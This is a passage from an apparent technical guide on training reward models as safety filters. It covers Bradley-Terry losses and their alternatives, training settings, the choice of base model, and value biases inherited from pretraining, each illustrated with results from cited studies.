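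None of this removes offsets entirely, because a feature that separates good responses from bad ones can also vary between prompts. Suppose part of the hidden state tracks violent vocabulary. Giving it a negative weight helps rank responses to dangerous requests, but it also lowers the score of every response to a harmless question about a war novel.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a neural network trained with this loss recovers the true scores up to an additive constant, given enough comparisons and some conditions on the network and the data. The guarantee applies to responses paired in the same way as in the training data. If the two responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, it doesn't extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts.

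One direct remedy is to penalise pairs whose average score is far from zero. Xu and colleagues add this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{r_c + r_r}{2}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty, apart from a constant factor, to train a 4-billion-parameter reward model that grades mathematical reasoning.

Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that offsets can substantially reduce accuracy. They trained small heads on a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the preferences of individual users. They then used each user's scores to label extra single responses as good or bad, which requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Without the penalty, training on these labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users whose pairs were in the main training data. With the penalty, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8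 points. When they trained on pairs alone, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so a developer looking only at pairwise accuracy would have seen no reason to use it.

The penalty puts zero halfway between the two responses in a typical pair, which is a sensible boundary for a safety filter if one response is safe and the other unsafe. If both are unsafe, as with two tattoo-gun guides, the better one ends up above zero. In most of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues audited, both responses are unsafe, so centring on those pairs would give many unsafe responses positive scores.

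Another remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts, which ties the scores of those prompts together. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons are also easier to judge, because responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality. In one worked example, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better at best-of-N, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. However, existing reward models labeled the pairs in these experiments, and people may find it much harder to decide whether a vague answer about drugs is worse than a rude joke.

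### A training run, step by step

**Formatting.** The program joins the prompt and response into one text using the base model's chat format, which marks where each turn begins and ends. The head computes the score from the last token, usually the marker that closes the response. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. A common bug is to take the score from a filler token instead of the last real token. The filter must later use exactly the same format, because a missing end marker can change the score.

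Xu and colleagues limit texts to 2,048 tokens. This limit would affect few pairs in the Skywork data of Liu and colleagues, where prompts average 96 tokens and responses 527. Cutting off the end of a response is risky for a safety filter, since the harmful part may come last. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, truncation makes both texts identical, so the reward gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Dropping pairs over the limit or removing the oldest turns of the conversation avoids both problems.

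Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a randomly initialised head. If the starting weights are small, all scores begin near zero, and the first batch should have a loss close to log 2, or 0.693. A much larger loss suggests the starting weights are too large.

**Batch size and learning rate.** The same 8-billion-parameter recipe uses 128 pairs per batch. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and falls along a cosine curve. The optimiser is AdamW, with a weight decay of 0.001. Training runs for two epochs (full passes through the 81,973 pairs) of about 640 steps each, or about 1,280 steps in total. The 27-billion-parameter model uses half the learning rate.

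**Full or low-rank updates.** Updating every parameter with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory needed to process the texts. A 600-million-parameter model needs about 10 gigabytes, which fits on many consumer graphics cards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory by freezing the original weights and learning a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The new head has no pretrained values to correct, so it still needs full training. LoRA usually works best with a learning rate roughly ten times higher than full training, so the rates given here don't apply to it.

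Freezing the whole network, saving its hidden states once and training only a head takes the least compute, but the results depend heavily on the data. Xu and colleagues tried this with an ordinary Bradley-Terry head on features from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The new head scored 7 points higher than the model's original head on one dataset and 4 points lower on another. Both datasets mixed simulated users with conflicting tastes, which a single score can't fit, so a dataset with one consistent safety policy might be easier.

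**Epochs.** Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, where the model memorises its training pairs instead of learning from them. Malik and colleagues tested up to three epochs on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two collections of pairs, 270,000 from the Tülu project and 80,000 from Skywork. Each cell gives the RewardBench 2 scores after one, two and three epochs.

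| Base model and pairs | Learning rate | Average score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2, 60.1, 60.0 | 76.7, 80.2, 82.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0, 63.5, 61.9 | 78.7, 81.1, 80.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6, 52.9, 49.8 | 75.3, 68.4, 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6, 66.7, 66.1 | 91.1, 88.0, 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4, 63.7, 62.2 | 88.0, 78.4, 79.8 |

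A second epoch raised the average in four of the five settings, but it raised the safety score in only two. In the Qwen setting, the average rose by 0.3 points while safety fell by 9.6. The safety part has 450 prompts, which gives each score a margin of error of about 3 or 4 points, so the 3-point drop with the Skywork pairs could be chance. The Qwen drop is too large to be chance, although it comes from a single run.

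The gradient may explain why extra epochs can do harm. By the second epoch, the model ranks most correctly labelled pairs well, so they have little further effect. A growing share of each update comes from pairs the model still gets wrong, including the mislabelled ones. At the highest learning rate, which was already the worst after one epoch, every further epoch reduced both scores.

**Choosing a checkpoint.** Saving the model several times during training lets the developer pick the best version using held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues used held-out pairs to stop training early when they retrained their models on a cleaned dataset. Validation loss and accuracy can disagree, because one pair misranked by 10 points adds as much loss as about 50 pairs like the tattoo-gun example. For a filter, the developer can track overall accuracy and also track accuracy separately on pairs of safe and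 unsafe responses and on over-refusal pairs. Public benchmarks are a poor basis for this choice. Liu and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score to 95.5 with further data selection but did not release it, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting.

### When Bradley-Terry is justified

Sun and colleagues describe the assumptions about annotators that the Bradley-Terry model requires. Every response has a fixed true quality. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's quality and picks the response with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. A normal distribution would instead give Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a very similar curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry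 as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

The assumption of equal spread is doubtful for safety data. Most annotators would agree that instructions for making methamphetamine are worse than a refusal, but they might split over two cautious answers about mixing medicines. Bradley-Terry can represent disagreement only by giving two responses similar scores, so it can't distinguish a pair on which annotators disagree strongly from one on which they see little difference.

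Preference data also contains too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately, because a response usually appears in only one. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, uses Bradley-Terry in the classical way, with a separate score for each model. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among its 130 models, so each model appears in more than 26,000 on average. Training a reward model works because one network scores all responses from their text, so each comparison also provides information about similar responses. The problem then becomes a form of logistic regression, and its success depends on how well the network's hidden states represent the relevant features of a response.

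### Training a classifier on the same pairs

Best-of-N needs only the right order, not accurate probabilities. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method: split every pair, label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the single responses. The classifier's output before the logistic curve serves as the score. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log(1-\sigma(r_r))$$

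They compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using prompts from HH-RLHF and the hidden states of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models labeled the pairs, with error rates from 5% to 38%. They tested both approaches on best-of-500 selection. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. BeaverTails estimates that about 27% of human harmlessness comparisons are wrong, which is well within the range where the classifiers did better.

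Liu and colleagues compared eight losses for training a 27-billion-parameter model, including the same classifier loss, which they call cross-entropy. On RewardBench, this loss gave the lowest average score of the eight but the highest safety score.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
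| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Cross-entropy (classifier) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

The classifier scores 21 points lower on chat than the plain loss, probably because both responses to an ordinary question are often good and the classifier still has to push one of them towards 0. Refusals and harmful replies are easier to label individually. The classifier's 2-point lead on safety is small, about 15 of 740 pairs. The temperature loss only divides the gap by a constant, yet it scores 0.7 points higher on safety than the plain loss, so minor changes in training can account for part of such a difference.

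Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier loss changes when both scores rise by the same amount, so its scores have a zero point. But that zero separates responses likely to win their comparison from those likely to lose it, not safe responses from unsafe ones. As with the centring penalty, the better of two tattoo-gun guides gets the same label as a proper refusal.

### Margins and ratings

Most of the other losses in the table change how the gap affects the loss. Focal loss gives even less weight to pairs the model already ranks well. Hinge loss is zero once a pair's gap exceeds a chosen margin, and margin mean squared error penalises any gap that differs from the margin. All of them depend only on $r_c - r_r$, so they constrain the prompt offset no more than the plain loss does. The plain loss had the best average, but four of the seven alternatives scored higher on safety.

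Those losses treat every pair alike, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response. The strength $m$ was 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Their margin loss, taken from Meta's Llama 2, requires a wider gap for stronger preferences, while their own scaled loss gives those pairs more weight:

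$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \ell_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

If the tattoo-gun refusal is much better than the guide, the margin loss treats the gap of 1.5 as −1.5, and the gradient factor rises from 0.182 to 0.818. The scaled loss instead triples the original factor to 0.547. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF could set $m$ for a safety model, with larger values for pairs whose responses differ more in severity.

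Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on nearly 7,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Annotators had also rated the same responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, which allowed a fair comparison between Bradley-Terry and regression models. A regression model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error.

| Training method | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
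| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry models rank responses about equally well, but only regression gives scores a fixed meaning. A predicted rating of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so Wang and colleagues recommend regression when a filter needs an absolute threshold. They say Bradley-Terry scores can be used only for relative comparisons. They trained their best model with regression, then with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, and finally extrapolated its weights. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so the later steps did not preserve the 0-to-4 scale. However, comparisons capture finer distinctions than ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently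 preferred one 45.5% of the time.

The table below shows each kind of loss for the tattoo-gun scores and for the same scores with 10 added. The regression loss is the sum of the two squared errors, assuming ratings of 3 and 1.

| Loss | Scores 1.2 and −0.3 | Scores 11.2 and 9.7 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.201 | 0.201 | choices |
| Margin, $m = 3$ | 1.701 | 1.701 | choices and their strength |
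| Scaled, $m = 3$ | 0.604 | 0.604 | choices and their strength |
| Plain with centring penalty | 0.203 | 1.293 | choices |
| Classifier on split pairs | 0.818 | 9.700 | choices |
| Regression | 4.93 | 142.93 | a rating for each response |

For a small model used only in best-of-N, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is a reasonable default, and the classifier is worth trying if the labels are noisy. The classifier also takes less memory to train, because the two responses in a pair don't have to be loaded together. A threshold filter benefits more from safety labels or severity ratings on individual responses, which can be used for regression or added to the Bradley-Terry loss, as in a cost model.

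There is little evidence on small models. The comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, respectively, and Sun and colleagues trained only small scoring models on frozen hidden states. The HelpSteer2 data contain no unsafe prompts or responses, so much of the 70-billion-parameter models' success on safety pairs must have come from the instruct checkpoint they started from.

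## Choosing the base model

A reward model starts with what its base model learned from trillions of tokens of text, and a few thousand preference pairs change only part of that knowledge. Choosing a better base model is therefore one of the cheapest ways to improve a filter. It needs no new labels, and two checkpoints of the same size cost about the same to run.

Many developers simply use a Llama model. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) tested whether other models would do better.

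### Forty base models, one small dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues trained two reward models from each of 40 chat models, which came from ten publishers and had 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained one with the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the other by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings, which cover the same responses. The regression models predict several ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, so they also searched for the weights that best combined these into one score. They tried ten learning rates for each model and method.

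They then divided the models into three size groups and compared each with the Llama model in its group. The table gives overall and safety scores on RewardBench for the Llama model and for the model with the best overall score.

| Method and size | Llama model | Overall | Safety | Best model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 58.0 | Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 67.6 |
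| Bradley-Terry, 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | 50.8 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, over 6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 69.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Regression, under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | 67.8 | 65.4 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| Regression, 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 87.7 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Regression, over 6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.6 | Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 88.4 |

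Gemma is Google's family of open models and Qwen is Alibaba's. Their overall gains over Llama range from 3 to 14 percentage points. The 14-point gain is partly due to size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. But Qwen 2.5 3B is slightly smaller than Llama 3.2 3B and still outperformed it by 13.6 points with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The best model overall isn't always the best on safety. When both were trained with regression, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 3.1 points higher than Llama 3.2 3B overall but 5.7 points lower on safety. Among models trained with Bradley-Terry, Phi-3 small had the highest safety score, 81.9, but came second overall.

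The training method also changed which base models scored well. Llama 3.2 3B scored 87.7 on safety with regression but only 50.8 with Bradley-Terry, and Falcon3 7B dropped from 89.7 to 50.5. Both Bradley-Terry scores are about the same as guessing. Across all 40 models, the published safety scores for the two methods correlate at only about 0.2, so a ranking of base models for regression is almost no help in choosing one for Bradley-Terry.

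Ahrabian and colleagues noticed much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss than with regression. Always favouring the more cautious response would score 66% on safety. Only 8 of their 40 Bradley-Terry models beat that score, compared with 33 regression models.

HelpSteer2 contains no unsafe prompts, so any skill the models showed on dangerous requests came from the base model, and training on helpfulness did not always bring it out. The study therefore shows how much safety knowledge a base model can contribute, but not how well that model would learn from safety pairs.

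### What each stage of training adds

Publishers usually release one instruct checkpoint, but the Allen Institute for AI also released the intermediate checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. Its developers started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and added supervised instruction tuning, preference tuning with DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta also built Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from that pretrained model, so all five checkpoints in the next table have the same architecture and pretraining.

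The RewardBench columns come from Ahrabian and colleagues. The RewardBench 2 column comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained Bradley-Terry models on about 350,000 preference pairs from Tülu and Skywork combined. All scores are for safety.

| Checkpoint used as base model | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | RewardBench 2, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.7 | not given | 82.7 |
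| Tülu 3 8B after supervised tuning | 84.9 | 59.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference tuning | 82.3 | 58.5 | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 | 69.5 | 89.6 |

Supervised tuning made by far the largest difference. In the regression runs, it raised the safety score by 20 points, from slightly below the always-cautious rule's 66% to 84.9%, probably because instruction tuning usually includes dangerous requests with proper refusals and the HelpSteer2 ratings don't. Hermes 3, which another developer built on the same pretrained Llama, reached 83.8%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one company's tuning method.

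The gain was only about 7 points on RewardBench 2. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the Skywork preference pairs include safety examples that teach some of what the pretrained model lacks, so one would expect a smaller gain. A developer with few safety pairs has more reason to start from an instruct checkpoint than one with hundreds of thousands.

Preference tuning seems to undo a little of the gain, since the safety score falls by 1 to 4 points in all three columns. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences slightly degrades other abilities. They also found that reinforcement learning meant to improve mathematics did not raise reasoning scores, but only 31% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about mathematics. The rest are about code.

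The evidence that starting from a preference-tuned checkpoint hurts safety is weak. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork pairs alone, the one started from the preference-tuned checkpoint scored 90.4 on safety, and the one started from the earlier checkpoint scored 88.0. With the Tülu pairs alone, the two scored almost the same. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has also been preference-tuned, did about as well as the supervised Tülu checkpoint or better. It doesn't seem worth looking for an intermediate checkpoint that a publisher hasn't released.

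### Which abilities carry over

A reward model often keeps its base model's particular strengths. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is good at mathematics for its size, and the reward model trained from it on the Skywork preference pairs scored 71.6 on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, higher than either of the 70-billion-parameter reward models in the same experiments.

Malik and colleagues also trained several instruct checkpoints on each set of pairs. For each combination, they reported the version with the highest average score. The table gives the safety scores of those versions.

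| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| Skywork | 92.0 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Both | 89.6 | 89.8 | 79.8 |

Llama leads Qwen on safety by 8 to 10 points in every row. With both sets of pairs, however, Qwen had the higher average, 73.3 to Llama's 72.8. A developer who looked only at the average would have picked Qwen, which was 10 points worse on safety. Qwen's instruct checkpoint scored 3 points lower on safety than its pretrained one, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

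These scores probably exaggerate Qwen's weakness. The Qwen model in the first row lost almost 10 points on safety in its second epoch, and after the first it would have scored above Llama. Choosing checkpoints by their average score can lead you to overlook a base model that would do well on safety.

Ahrabian and colleagues found the opposite order, with Qwen 2.5 7B ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on safety under both methods. The two studies used different training data, but their different benchmarks may also explain part of the disagreement. A base model that favors refusals would lose points on RewardBench's over-refusal pairs and gain points on RewardBench 2, whose safety section has no such pairs. Neither team tested this explanation, but a developer can check it by scoring over-refusal pairs separately.

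The base model can still affect a reward model's scores even with a lot of training data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million pairs, yet the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7 on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B scored 94.0. Their overall scores differed more, at 84.1 and 78.4. With this much data, the choice of base model seems to matter less for safety than for other skills.

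### How well public benchmarks predict the result

Training 40 candidates takes a lot of compute, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to predict the results from numbers that model publishers already report. They compared reward model performance with each base model's scores on 33 benchmarks, parameter count, and number of pretraining tokens.

Several benchmarks had a correlation above 0.8 with reward model scores. With 40 models, a correlation above about 0.32 is statistically significant. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions written to fool language models.

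A high correlation is easier to get than it sounds when the models range from half a billion to 10 billion parameters, since the smallest ones do poorly at almost everything. Someone choosing between good candidates needs a benchmark that identifies the best few. Ahrabian and colleagues measured this as coverage:

$$C(k) = \frac{\text{models in the top } k \text{ on both the benchmark and RewardBench}}{k}$$

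A benchmark's coverage at k = 5 is 0.4 if two of its five best models are also among the five best reward models. The researchers kept only benchmarks that met a lenient standard: coverage of at least 0.4 at k = 5 and 0.7 at k = 10. Even ANLI, the best of them, had fairly low coverage for the top few models. The model with the highest ANLI score would usually make a decent reward model, but often not the best one.

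A combination of benchmarks did better. The researchers fitted a regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero, which left five: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), an instruction-following test (IFEval), a test covering implicit hate speech (ToxiGen), and the number of parameters. On average, the resulting formula's choices overlapped with the true top five to ten models 18% more than the best single benchmark's choices did. The researchers appear to have measured this overlap on the same 40 models they used to fit the formula, so it would probably be smaller for new models.

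The formula's average error was 3.2 points. Among the regression models, the best scored 88.1 and the fifth best 84.2, so an error of that size can easily change the order of the top models. Adding an estimate of what was in each model's pretraining data reduced the error to 1.7 points. To make the estimate, the researchers sampled a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and measured the probability each model assigned to them. That takes more work than reading a table of benchmark scores, and it may not take less compute than training two or three candidates.

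Benchmarks are therefore useful for ruling out weak candidates but not for picking the best one. They are even less reliable for a safety filter, because the formula predicts the overall score, and the model with the best overall score may not have the best safety score. The 40 models date from 2024 or earlier, so ranking newer checkpoints requires new tests.

### Should the filter share the generator's base model?

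Malik and colleagues recommend that a reward model used for reinforcement learning share its lineage with the generator, meaning that both should come from the same sequence of checkpoints. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise the reward model's scores. In their experiments, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B against 17 reward models. They also used the reward models to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses from the same generator (best-of-16), without changing it.

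The table leaves out three reward models deliberately trained on flipped preferences. Before reinforcement learning, the generator averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. Best-of-16 used a different set of tasks, so the last two columns can't be compared with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, including Tülu pairs (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
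| Tülu base, Skywork pairs only (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the generator in reinforcement learning. In best-of-16 sampling, where a reward model only has to choose among finished responses, they outperformed all the others despite coming from a different model family than the generator. Across a larger set of 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance.

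This is encouraging for a filter, which never changes the generator's parameters. But the best-of-16 tasks covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions, not safety, and the experiment didn't involve blocking responses below a threshold. Tülu and Llama Instruct also share the same pretrained model, so the mismatch in the table is only in their later training. The results don't show what happens when a Qwen-based filter scores a Llama generator's unsafe responses.

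One modest reason to choose a filter from a different family than the generator is that reward models can favour answers from related models. When Malik and colleagues gave reward models eight language models' answers to 977 chat prompts, the reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models with the same training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also found that five strong reward models favoured the styles of particular language models. If a filter raises the scores of all of a related model's responses, unsafe ones could score higher too, although neither study measured that.

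A reward model used to check a filter can also miss the filter's mistakes if the two share a base model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models disagreed more when their base models were pretrained with different random seeds than when they shared a seed. When one reward model picked the best of N responses, a second one built on the same pretrained network overestimated the quality of the winner because it tended to repeat the first one's errors. A second reward model is therefore a better check on a filter if it comes from a different family.

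### Values inherited from pretraining

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the labelled answer. The base model can also influence how a reward model scores answers that the training pairs don't rank. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases using one-word answers to questions about values.

In earlier work, Christian and a partly different team invented exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because each answer is a single token, this finds the best and worst answers with certainty, without sampling. The same developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference pairs, but the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one based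 on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across ten public reward models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

The 2026 study used ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. The researchers wrote 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse text. One dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "friends").

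For the "best thing" prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" prompts, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In a search of the tokens the two families share, even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

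Results for the second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, were less clear. On "best thing" prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care reversed on the "worst thing" prompts. Authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same order on both sets of prompts, which suggests that those differences come more from a model's tendency to score certain words highly than from what it treats as good.

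### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then examined the language models on which the reward models were built. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning, so the difference must have begun in pretraining.

They confirmed this with a neat piece of mathematics. Reinforcement learning against a reward model makes high-reward answers more probable. The same relation works in reverse: given two language models, one can calculate the reward that would have turned one into the other. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ from the two models, this implicit reward is

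$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $c(x)$ is an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, as with the offset in a Bradley-Terry model. The raw formula works badly on a whole vocabulary. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000, though neither would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

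$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1+\pi_2)\,(\log \pi_2-\log \pi_1)$$

To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. When they compared the original Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

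### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in their training data and settings, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruct checkpoints of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same Bradley-Terry loss, learning rate and pairs. One set of runs used about 77,000 Skywork pairs, and another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. All runs used low-rank updates and lasted two epochs. During training, they saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the search over every token.

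With the Skywork pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training without ever closing. The source of the pairs made little difference to the gap, but using more pairs shrank it, and about 100,000 were needed to largely remove it.

That number applies only to these two families. In an additional experiment, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one. Its gap to the Llama model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have widened. The gap remained with the largest dataset. Llama- and Gemma-based models from another team also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their loss included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also have preserved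 the base model's values.

The evidence for inheritance is strong because the same difference appears in the pretrained models, the instruct checkpoints, the public reward models and the controlled runs. The figure of 100,000 pairs is much less certain because it comes from a few runs with small models, and the published training curves use a single question.

### What inherited values mean for a safety filter

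The question "What is the greatest thing in the world?" has no correct answer, and ordinary preference pairs contain almost nothing about whether freedom is better than love. Training on them with the Bradley-Terry loss therefore does little to change how the reward model scores such answers, and it mostly keeps the preferences it inherited from its base model. A safety dataset contains thousands of direct comparisons between refusals and harmful replies, such as guides to building a weapon, so training can change the scores of those responses much faster.

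Benchmark results support this distinction, with no sign that favouring love or freedom stops a model from recognising which response refuses a dangerous request. Four of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied are also among the leaders on RewardBench 2. The three Gemma-based models, each with 27 billion parameters, scored between 94.2 and 96.9 on safety. The Llama-based model, with 8 billion, scored 91.8, and its smaller size may explain the difference.

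Base models do affect harm detection in other ways, though. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compares three base models of about 8 billion parameters as guard classifiers for conversations with AI companions. All three were trained with the same labelled data, settings and random seed. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reached 73.5% accuracy, the general-purpose Qwen3 reached 68.3%, and Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's own guard model, reached 67.0%. The gap between the two guard models is nearly as large as Llama's lead over Qwen in the RewardBench 2 safety scores. Earlier safety training did not guarantee higher accuracy, since Qwen3Guard scored slightly lower than Qwen3. Each figure comes from one run, with labels for single responses instead of preference pairs.

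Inherited values are most likely to matter in borderline cases that few training pairs cover. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed antidepressant. One response says it's the user's body and the user's decision, and another talks about the people who would be worried. Either could be safe or unsafe, depending on whether it warns the user to see a doctor first. A Llama-based filter might score an unsafe answer slightly too high if it appeals to independence, and a Gemma-based filter might do the same if it appeals to relationships. Nobody seems to have tested this.

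The test would be cheap. For each of about 100 borderline prompts, a developer can write four responses: safe and unsafe, each in a version that stresses independence and a version that stresses relationships. Two averages then matter:

- the safety gap: how much higher the safe response scores than the unsafe one in the same style;
- the style gap: how much the score changes between styles when the advice is equally safe.

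The four responses answer the same prompt, so any offset in their scores for that prompt cancels out of the gaps between them. If the safety gap is 4 points and the style gap is 0.3, the values inherited from the base model hardly matter. If the style gap is 2 points, wording alone could push the scores of many unsafe answers over the filter's threshold.

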